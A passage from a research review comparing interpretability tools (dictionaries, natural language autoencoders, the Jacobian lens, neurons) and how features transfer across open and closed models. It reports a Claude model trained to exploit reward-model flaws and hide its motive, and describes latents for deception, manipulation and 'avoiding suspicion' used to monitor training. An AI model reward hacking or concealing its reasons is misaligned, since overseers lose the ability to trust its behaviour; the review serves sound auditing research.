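Gemma 2 may also make latents seem more stable than they are in other models. In Delisle and Tan's tests, the most important latents recurred most reliably in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the models with the most widely used dictionaries. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only 6% of the top 50 recurred without a correction. A researcher who learned to rank latents on Gemma and then applied the same method to Qwen could end up studying mostly latents that would not recur in another training run. Testing more seeds on Gemma also can't show whether a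 concept found there exists in another model.

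## Would other interpretability tools be worth more to share?

Other tools might be worth more, but few tests have compared them directly with sparse autoencoders. Since May 2026, researchers have released two tools for open models that describe activations in words. Goodfire now argues that people can understand most of a model's own neurons without a dictionary. Neurons come with the model, so nobody has to train them separately, and a new seed can't change them.

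### Turning an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like an SAE, but with a written description in place of the list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each NLA from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one word in its prompt and describes it in a few short paragraphs, under 500 tokens in all.
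2. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a new activation, ĥ.
3. Training makes the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², as small as possible.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input, so the researchers start by fine-tuning both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of many short texts, each paired with the activation at the end of its text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and gets more reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

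This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code, so the researchers tested for one by translating descriptions into French, paraphrasing them and shuffling their bullet points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False details are a more serious problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Readers can check claims about the text against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way.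 The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

One way to test a description is to edit it. The researchers took a description from a point where Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to rhyme with "rabbit" and replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice. They rebuilt an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

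Training an NLA costs more than training a dictionary, but not vastly more. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or about $1,700 at the price used earlier, not counting the first stage of training. A dictionary with 131,000 entries for one layer of that model would cost about $1,000 by the same arithmetic. The difference in compute is much larger when the tools are used. Writing 500 tokens about one activation with an NLA takes roughly 10,000 times as many operations as finding the active latents in a dictionary with 262,000 entries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

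The released NLAs are for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, according to a comment in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an online discussion of the release. Half of the activations used in their reinforcement learning came from chats, so they may suit chat models better than the many dictionaries made for base models do.

### An audit with both tools

The most direct comparison with dictionaries comes from the same paper. Anthropic's researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. The training text for Haiku included an invented Oxford study that listed 52 of these flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Haiku learned to act on 47 of them and to hide why.

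AI agents then investigated this model with different sets of tools, including an NLA and an SAE for the same layer. To succeed, an agent had to find that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws. Agents with the NLA could do this without access to training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any configuration. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

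This is good evidence that free text can express something a dictionary lacks, but the test favoured the NLA. The researchers built it from the misbehaving model itself, whose weights already contained knowledge of the invented study, while they trained the SAE only on general text. A developer auditing its own model could have this advantage, but an outsider who downloads an NLA for Llama 3.3 70B and applies it to someone else's fine-tuned version would not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions, but did not study it carefully.

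The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but never reward models. The NLA helped agents explain the habits but did not help them find significantly more.

### Words that an activation makes likelier later

The Jacobian lens gives a list of words instead of a description. It measures which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate it in two steps. They first measure how a small change to the activation h at one layer alters the model's final-layer activations, at the same token and all later ones. Averaging this effect over tokens and 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer. They then apply the model's own output step to Jh:

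word scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here W converts a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, norm rescales the activation as the model does, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J left the activation unchanged, this formula would be the logit lens from the Taboo experiment.

Suppose activations have two numbers, and the final score for "summer" is the first of them. For a middle-layer activation of (0, 2), the logit lens gives "summer" a score of 0. But if raising the second number by 1 at this layer raises the first number at the final layer by 0.8 on average, the Jacobian lens gives "summer" a score of 1.6, before rescaling.

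mlx.void.app's *The Jacobian lens* has a real example from a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. On the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"), the Jacobian lens ranked "season" and "summer" near the top in the middle layers. The logit lens ranked both 999th or lower.

The lens can also pick up reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

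To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers split its representations of various concepts into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another. The new word entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the lens part, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

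The lens can't describe most of an activation. Its directions accounted for at most 10% of the total variance at any layer, and in roughly the first third of the model the words were mostly noise. In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss a disposition that no one word captures or that the model can't put into words at all.

A lens is much cheaper to make than a dictionary. Calculating J directly takes one backward pass through the model per prompt for each number in the activation. For Gemma 2 9B, with 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, covering every layer takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or six H100-hours costing $17. Releasing a lens therefore saves users little money, though it saves them the work of fitting one.

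Neuronpedia has published ready-made lenses for a range of open models. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) used one on a MacBook to turn a few words into a steering direction for Qwen3-1.7B. The method worked well for simple behaviours, such as writing in capitals, but was unreliable for those that a few words don't describe well.

### Reading neurons without a dictionary

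Goodfire's argument concerns the neurons inside MLP blocks, not the individual positions in the residual stream. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the block's input x, called the gate and the up value. In most current models, its activation is:

a = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The neuron then multiplies its activation, a, by a fixed direction, w, and adds the result to the residual stream. Since a can be positive or negative, a neuron has two poles, which may respond to different things.

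Nick Cammarata of Goodfire had helped find some of the original evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He attributed much of the apparent mixing to weak tools and correctable design flaws in early image models, and much of the rest to neurons whose role had spread to related things. For example, a language-model neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

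In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata describes similar results in Kimi K3 and other models with trillions of parameters, which are far larger than any model with a public dictionary. These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the reader includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact figures.

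*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provided more detailed evidence in November. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

They then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that strongly activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such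 a replacement could repair.

The 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy contrast, a weakness also seen in evaluations of dictionary labels. The predicted replacement is better evidence because it tests how strongly a neuron activates at each token and whether that matters to the model. The descriptions mainly cover activations in roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range, where Tigges and colleagues found that the neuron has most of its influence.

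Some support comes from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same for both. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to read these outputs, so the two tools can work together.

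### Replies to Goodfire

Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, in which larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. For the same 2.9% rise in loss, Gemma 3 270M needed about 14,000 neurons per token and Gemma 3 27B needed about 286,000, an average of some 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. Dictionaries commonly use 10 to 150 latents per layer for each token, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because dictionaries don't have to meet the same limit on loss. Even if every neuron had one clear job, a person couldn't read thousands of them per layer, so software would have to do it.

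Goodfire had also left one always-active expert out of its count. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the share needed rose from 7.8% to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model or tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

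*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different objection, about the choice of text. It points out that safety researchers care most about unfamiliar situations, and asks whether the descriptions would hold for jailbreaks, nonsense text or patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt. Dictionaries have the same weakness, as shown by the base-model SAEs that failed on chat models.

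*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some evidence on how useful neurons in open models are in practice. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Comparing the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

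### What would still be worth sharing?

If Goodfire is right, much of the computing that released dictionaries save would no longer be needed. Researchers could study any open model on the day of its release, without waiting for someone to train a suite of dictionaries. By February 2026, Goodfire had retired its own SAE demonstration and API. Interest has shifted at Anthropic too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a move away from trying to break models down completely and towards research that could help safety work within 18 months.

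Someone would still have to find out what each neuron does. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, each of which can activate positively or negatively, so there are about 918,000 poles to label. Labelling every pole once would cost about $800 at EleutherAI's price for labelling latents. Using agents to run experiments on each neuron would presumably cost far more, as would testing the labels.

Shared neuron labels should also last longer than labels for latents. Everyone who downloads a model gets the same neurons with the same numbers, so work on that model can accumulate in one place, whereas labels for latents apply to only one dictionary. Neuronpedia already hosts 8.6 million neurons from ten models, with explanations that researchers contributed.

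Neurons would not replace dictionaries everywhere. They describe only what MLP blocks compute, while SAEs can also cover attention outputs and the residual stream.

### Comparing the tools

The costs in the table are estimates at late-2026 prices, and the judgements about surprises and checking rest on the few studies available.

| Tool | Cost to make | Cost to run | Coverage | Can it surface the unexpected? | How easy is it to check? |
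|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | About $390 per layer for a 9B model | Low | Any layer or site, in the models that have one | Sometimes, if a latent exists and the user can pick it out | Moderate: users can test latents on new text, but another seed may give different ones |
| NLA | More than $1,700 for one layer of a 27B model | Very high | One layer each, in four open models | Yes, it found a hidden motive in one audit | Hard: the text is fluent but often wrong in its details |
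| Jacobian lens | About $17 for all layers of a 9B model | Low | All but the early layers; mainly single-token concepts | Yes, if a single word can express it | Fairly easy: swap two words' directions and see whether the answer changes |
| Neurons | Nothing to train; about $800 for simple labels on an 8B model | Low for one neuron, high for thousands | Every MLP block of any open model | Promising in audits of fine-tuned models | Fairly easy: switch the neuron off, or predict its activation on new text |

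Few of these differences come from direct comparisons. The audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 compared an NLA with an SAE, but outsiders can't repeat it because the model is closed. The logit lens did at least as well as a dictionary in the Taboo game, which is encouraging for the Jacobian lens, a related but more accurate method. Researchers have compared lenses with one another, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) points to a benchmark for them called WorkspaceBench. According to inneratom-ai, work from November 2025 by the research organisation Transluce found circuits of neurons that were as sparse and faithful as circuits of SAE latents.

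No published study appears to have tested all four tools on the same open model and task. Llama 3.3 70B would be a good place to start, because it has a public dictionary and a public NLA, and the 56 AuditBench models with hidden behaviours are all versions of it. Its neurons can be used without further training, and training a lens would take little compute compared with the audits. Such a test would also show whether an NLA made from the original model works on versions with behaviours it was not trained on.

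## Do features found in one model recur in others?

Many features recur across models, at least among open models. Dictionaries trained on a base model usually still work on its chat version, and a core set of latents recurs even across models from different companies. But matching methods find no clear counterpart for many latents, and a latent that responds to the same texts in two models may play a different role in each. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

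### How to match latents from two models

When two dictionaries describe the same model, researchers can match latents by the angle between their directions. That doesn't work for two different models. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers and one in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so researchers can't measure an angle between them. Even when the counts match, the hundredth number in one model doesn't correspond to the hundredth in the other, unless one model began as a copy of the other.

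The simplest alternative is to run both models on the same text and correlate the latents' values. Suppose the first model has a latent for days of the week, and a researcher wants to find its partner among three latents in the second model:

| Latent | "Monday" | "the" | "Friday" | "bank" | "June" | Correlation with the days latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days (first model) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | – |
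| P (second model) | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Q (second model) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.41 |
| R (second model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −0.56 |

The days latent averages 2, so its deviations are 2, −2, 2, −2 and 0. P averages 3, and its deviations are 6, −3, 3, −3 and −3. The products of each pair add up to 30, and the correlation is 30 ÷ √(16 × 72) = 0.88. P is the best match, and its larger values don't matter because correlation ignores scale.

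This method needs the same tokens in both models, but model families often split text differently. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore extend a window of tokens in each model until both windows cover the same text, then compare the activations from the two windows.

A second approach compares how latents are arranged within each model. Suppose that in the first model, the days latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a months latent and 0.1 with a banking latent, while months and banking have a similarity of 0.3. If the same similarities in the second model are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.25, their ranking is the same, even though the directions can't be compared directly between models. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between latents in one model with the distances between their partners in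 the other. SVCCA, a related measure, finds the linear combinations of the two sets of directions that correlate most strongly. A perfect match scores 1 on either measure.

The third approach is to train one joint dictionary on both models. A crosscoder can do this with activations from two models instead of several layers. Each latent then has one value per token but two directions, d₁ for the first model and d₂ for the second. Researchers often compare their lengths:

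first model's share = ‖d₁‖ ÷ (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A share near 0.5 suggests that both models use the latent, and a share near 1 suggests that only the first does. Joint training encourages the two models to share latents, so it finds more matches than separate training. However, the training itself may produce some of those matches.

### Base and chat versions of one model

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models, then applied each SAE to the other version. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base SAE preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the chat SAE did, although it used more active latents. Swapping also worked for a small Qwen model but failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat versions have unusually different weights.

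These tests left out the largest activations, which the swapped SAEs couldn't reconstruct. These activations made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Training the Mistral base SAE on another 5 million tokens solved the problem, far fewer than the 800 million needed to train one from scratch. A few such activations can greatly worsen an average score, so the very poor scores of the Gemma 4 E4B base dictionaries on the chat model don't necessarily mean that most of their latents had stopped working.

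DeepMind relied on this kind of transfer when it adapted Gemma Scope 2's base dictionaries to the chat models. McDougall and colleagues point out that researchers can compare the base and chat dictionaries directly.

Transfer can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing one token after another. SAEs trained on the base model worked well on the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest one.

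Good reconstruction doesn't show which latents are new in the chat model. To find these, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder with an L1 penalty produced 3,176 latents that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most of them were artefacts. There were two causes:

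- The penalty can shrink a latent's base direction to zero when the base model uses the concept only weakly.
- The crosscoder can describe the same concept with one latent in the chat model and a combination of others in the base model.

The researchers detected these errors by measuring how much each supposedly chat-only latent could still explain in the base model. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which wrongly identified far fewer latents as chat-only. Its chat-only latents included ones for harmful requests, offensive stereotypes, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that mark the structure of a conversation.

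Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents help explain why the two models' predictions differ. They ranked 3,176 latents by how specific they were to the chat model, added the top half to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. This closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens of a reply, compared with 6% for the bottom half. Dictionaries trained only on base models are therefore likely to miss some of the latents most important to safety researchers, including several related to refusal. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether chat training had created the chat-specific latents or had changed when existing ones become active.

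### Smaller and larger models of one family

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used public dictionaries to compare models of different sizes. They paired latents by correlation, then measured whether the pairs were arranged similarly in both models. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

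These scores describe only the best-matched latents. The researchers dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. This left only 10% to 30% of the pairs in each comparison. They ran the Gemma models on 22,500 tokens. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would be active only about twice in that sample, too few times to identify its partner reliably. Some discarded pairs may therefore be real matches, so the low share kept doesn't mean the other latents exist in only one model.

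Similarity also varied by subject. Between two small Pythia models, latents for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, latents for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, translate between models directly. They learn a matrix P and an offset b that predict the larger model's activation from the smaller one's:

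h(large) ≈ P · h(small) + b

A second mapping goes the other way. To test both mappings, the researchers began processing text in one Gemma 2 model, translated the activation and finished in the other. Going from 9B to 2B raised the prediction loss by 8% compared with the normal 2B model, while going from 2B to 9B raised it by 39% compared with the normal 9B model. The smaller model's activations apparently lack information that the larger model needs.

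The same method can move a whole dictionary between models. Moving one from Gemma 2 2B to 9B raised the fraction of variance unexplained from 0.21 to 0.42, partly because the moved directions can cover at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. The moved dictionary is too inaccurate to use as it is, but a good starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, training that started from a moved dictionary needed 30% to 50% less compute to explain about 90% of the variance.

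Some kinds of latent transfer better than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, such as turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They called latents that were active on every version structural (for example, one for the last comma in a list) and the rest semantic. Between two sizes of GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models use much of their extra space for more specific meanings.

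Safety researchers can learn only so much from small models, because a dictionary can't reveal an ability that its model doesn't have. In the experiments on evaluation awareness, for example, models with 2 billion parameters or fewer could barely distinguish tests from real use. A larger model's latent for recognising tests might have no counterpart in a small model, or one that responds only to the format of test questions.

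### Models from different families

The scale of activations is one of the largest differences between model families. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). At the layers they used, typical activation sizes differed by a factor of about 1,000. When the active latents were selected using all four models jointly, Gemma's large activations gave it 93% of the influence over the selection. The researchers corrected this by weighting the models equally. Differences in the shape of activations can also be a problem. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction dominates the activations far more in some models than in others.

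The joint dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active on each token. It explained 80% of the variance in the four models on average, compared with 83% for separate dictionaries. When 128 latents were selected separately for each model on the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four.

Ognev and colleagues also counted how many models used each latent. About 13,600 latents were active on at least one token in 1,000 in at least one model. Of these, 79% passed that threshold in all four models, 12% in two or three, and 8% in only one. Even the 8% may be too high, because only 22% of the latents that seemed specific to one model in an earlier count, on a fifth as much text, were still specific in the larger sample. The other 19,000 or so latents were too rare to classify this way, so the test provides little evidence about the rare concepts that an auditor may be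 looking for.

The training method accounts for part of this agreement, because it rewards latents whose values in one model can be used to reconstruct another model's activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing this reward lowered the median correlation between models from 0.87 to 0.70. Training a separate dictionary for each model is a fairer test of whether the same latents appear independently. When the researchers did this and matched the latents afterwards, the correlations were a little over half as high as in the joint dictionary.

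Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, found similar agreement with a dictionary shared between Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. They listed each model's 32 strongest latents on the same text, then divided the number that two lists had in common by the number of distinct latents across both. The result was about 0.6, so roughly 24 of the 32 were the same. OLMo scored just as well, although it wasn't used to train the dictionary.

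| Comparison | Measure | Score | Random baseline | Left unmatched | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, separate dictionaries | SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 | 70% to 90% of pairs dropped | Lan and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B chat and Llama 3.1 8B base, separate dictionaries | SVCCA | 0.30 | – | 93% of pairs dropped | Lan and colleagues |
| Four families, separate dictionaries | Strongest 50 tokens for a latent that coincide | 13.5 | About 0 | – | Ognev and colleagues |
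| Four families, joint dictionary | Strongest 50 tokens for a latent that coincide | 31.5 | About 0 | 21% of common latents not used by all four | Ognev and colleagues |
| Five families, joint dictionary | Overlap of the 32 strongest latents | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.001 | – | Kim, Mun and Han |

Scores in different rows are comparable only if they use the same measure. The random baselines are easy to beat because some latents are active on a large share of all text, so two models' lists would overlap more than random lists even if the models were given different passages. A perfect score is unrealistic for separate dictionaries, since even two training runs on the same model can produce mostly different latents.

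Researchers could in principle label one joint dictionary carefully and reuse the labels for many models. Ognev and colleagues froze their joint dictionary and trained only the parts that connect it to a new model, which took about 45 minutes on one GPU in the quickest cases. For the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B and for Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, the frozen dictionary explained as much variance as one trained for that model alone. But few of the labels are good enough yet. Only 10.6% of the label-and-model pairs tested passed the researchers' threshold for clarity, although the separate dictionaries did no better.

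### What one model has and another lacks

For safety research, the differences between models may matter more than the similarities, because latents unique to a new model could point to behaviour that existing tests don't cover. Standard crosscoders are poor at finding these latents because their training favours shared ones, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of their dictionary for each model and left the rest for both. Since they chose that percentage themselves, the number of exclusive latents doesn't show how different the models are.

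The researchers first compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B. One Qwen latent controlled how closely answers followed the views of the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers raised it, the model answered a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, and when they suppressed it, the model answered more truthfully. A Llama latent had a similar effect on claims of American superiority. The Qwen latent appeared in every training run, and the Llama latent appeared in four of five.

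Most of the supposedly exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers had to filter them by label and test the promising ones by steering, and they recommend the method only as a first screen. Earlier research had also led them to expect political latents.

A second comparison was between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, and a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. In gpt-oss-20b, the researchers found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known about beforehand. Raising that latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. The two models differ in developer, architecture and training, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

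### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning-trained models

To isolate the effect of a mixture-of-experts design, researchers would need to compare models that are otherwise alike. *Qwen-Scope* allows a reasonable comparison because it includes dictionaries for both Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same series. No published study appears to have matched latents between the two.

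*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) adds a little more evidence on reasoning training. It used crosscoders to compare base models with two kinds of trained version. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate complete solutions, produced many latents that were almost unique to the trained model. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, kept most of the base model's latents. If this holds more widely, a base dictionary should transfer better to a model trained with reinforcement learning than to one trained with supervised fine-tuning. But the method relies on the lengths of latents' directions, which misled researchers in the Gemma 2 comparison, so the apparently new latents need the same checks.

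The changes from supervised fine-tuning can be concentrated in a few latents. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) used one dictionary for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on mathematics. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Zeroing the most-changed latents quickly reduced the model's score on mathematics problems, while zeroing random latents did not. However, random latents are a weak control because many are probably inactive on mathematics. Latents that are equally active on these problems but changed little would be a better control.

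### Same concept, same mechanism, same intervention

A match between latents can support three claims: that both models represent a concept, that they use it in the same way, and that steering it has the same effect in both. The scores so far mostly concern the first. In the four-model dictionary, measures of how well a label predicts a latent's activations correlated at about 0.9 between models, while a measure of how strongly each latent promotes particular words in the output correlated at only 0.48. Two models can therefore represent the same concept but use it differently.

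*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) directly compared the mechanisms of transformers with those of Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Most latents were similar, as was the overall structure of the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern by finding what followed last time. But the details of the circuit differed in a way that comparing latents alone would not have revealed. Mamba stores information about a token one position later, and transformers show no such delay.

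Chen and colleagues moved a latent from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium and found that it kept its original function but also gained a new one. In the smaller model, the latent made an attention head focus more on the first token, which in effect switches the head off. It did the same to a head in the larger model, but it also had the opposite effect there.

Steering with transferred directions gives mixed results even within a model family. When Chen and colleagues moved directions for particular languages between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some worked as well as directions made for the target model and others did nothing. Directions for more common languages tended to transfer better. Across families, Jiralerspong and Bricken used their shared latents to translate a direction for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, from Llama to Qwen, and it made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. But when they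 used a separate linear mapping to translate the Qwen latent for Communist Party views, it had almost no effect on Llama.

Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude from the failure only that Llama has no single direction that plays the same role. Llama may still contain information about those views. Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that two models share a mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that was normally inactive. A translated direction could likewise force a behaviour that the second model ordinarily produces by other means.

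## What can open models tell us about closed frontier systems?

Open models can show that a kind of behaviour is possible and help researchers decide which methods to try on a closed system. They are a poor guide to how often a closed system misbehaves, or to which latent is responsible when it does. Researchers can compare open and closed models directly in only a few cases, because developers of closed models publish findings about activations but not the activations themselves. No developer appears to have released dictionary weights for a closed frontier model.

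### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) described three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized chat model. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, though 65% of those in the largest were dead, leaving roughly 12 million. The paper reported latents for backdoors in code, lying, power-seeking and bioweapons, but warned against reading much into this finding, since a model can represent lying without lying.

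Readers could look at the texts that activated each latent, including a random sample. They could not download the dictionaries or record activations, and they did not learn the model's size. The researchers explained that the model was proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". Templeton (2026), a later version of the paper, describes the same dictionaries.

Two weeks after Anthropic, OpenAI announced a dictionary with 16 million latents for GPT-4 in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024). OpenAI also released a paper, training code and a website for browsing latents from GPT-4 and GPT-2 small. But it released dictionary weights only for GPT-2 small, and gave no reason in the announcement for withholding the others. The announcement reports that the GPT-4 dictionary lost a lot of information. When GPT-4 ran on the reconstructed activations, it performed like a model trained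 with about a tenth of the compute.

More recent evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on suppressing the model's internal signs that it is being tested. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) lists SAE latents, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation.

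Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came two months later. hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, with latents for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to hugobowne's *Section 4b*, Anthropic also used latents for deception, reward hacking and other concerns to monitor transcripts from the model's training.

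At least one leading developer still finds dictionaries useful, despite the negative results on open models. But outsiders see only the examples the developer selects, and they can't test whether a linear probe would have found the same things.

| Closed model | What the developer made | What outsiders received | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Three dictionaries, with up to 34 million latents | A paper and example texts for latents | Dictionaries, activations, model size |
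| GPT-4 | A dictionary with 16 million latents | A paper, code and a browser; weights for GPT-2 small only | Dictionary, activations |
| GPT-4o | A dictionary with 2.1 million latents | A paper with training settings and examples for the main latents | Dictionary, activations |
| Claude Mythos Preview | An SAE for one layer | Findings and selected examples in a system card | SAE, activations |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) | A paper, selected descriptions, training code, and NLAs for four open models | NLAs for Claude, activations |

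The 2026 release of NLAs, which describe activations in words, lets outsiders test the method on open models, but not check what Anthropic found in Claude. Even Claude's behaviour can be hard to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt stating that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They note that the result depended on small details of the set-up and that they could not reproduce it through the public API, the only access outsiders have.

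### Misaligned personas in GPT-4o

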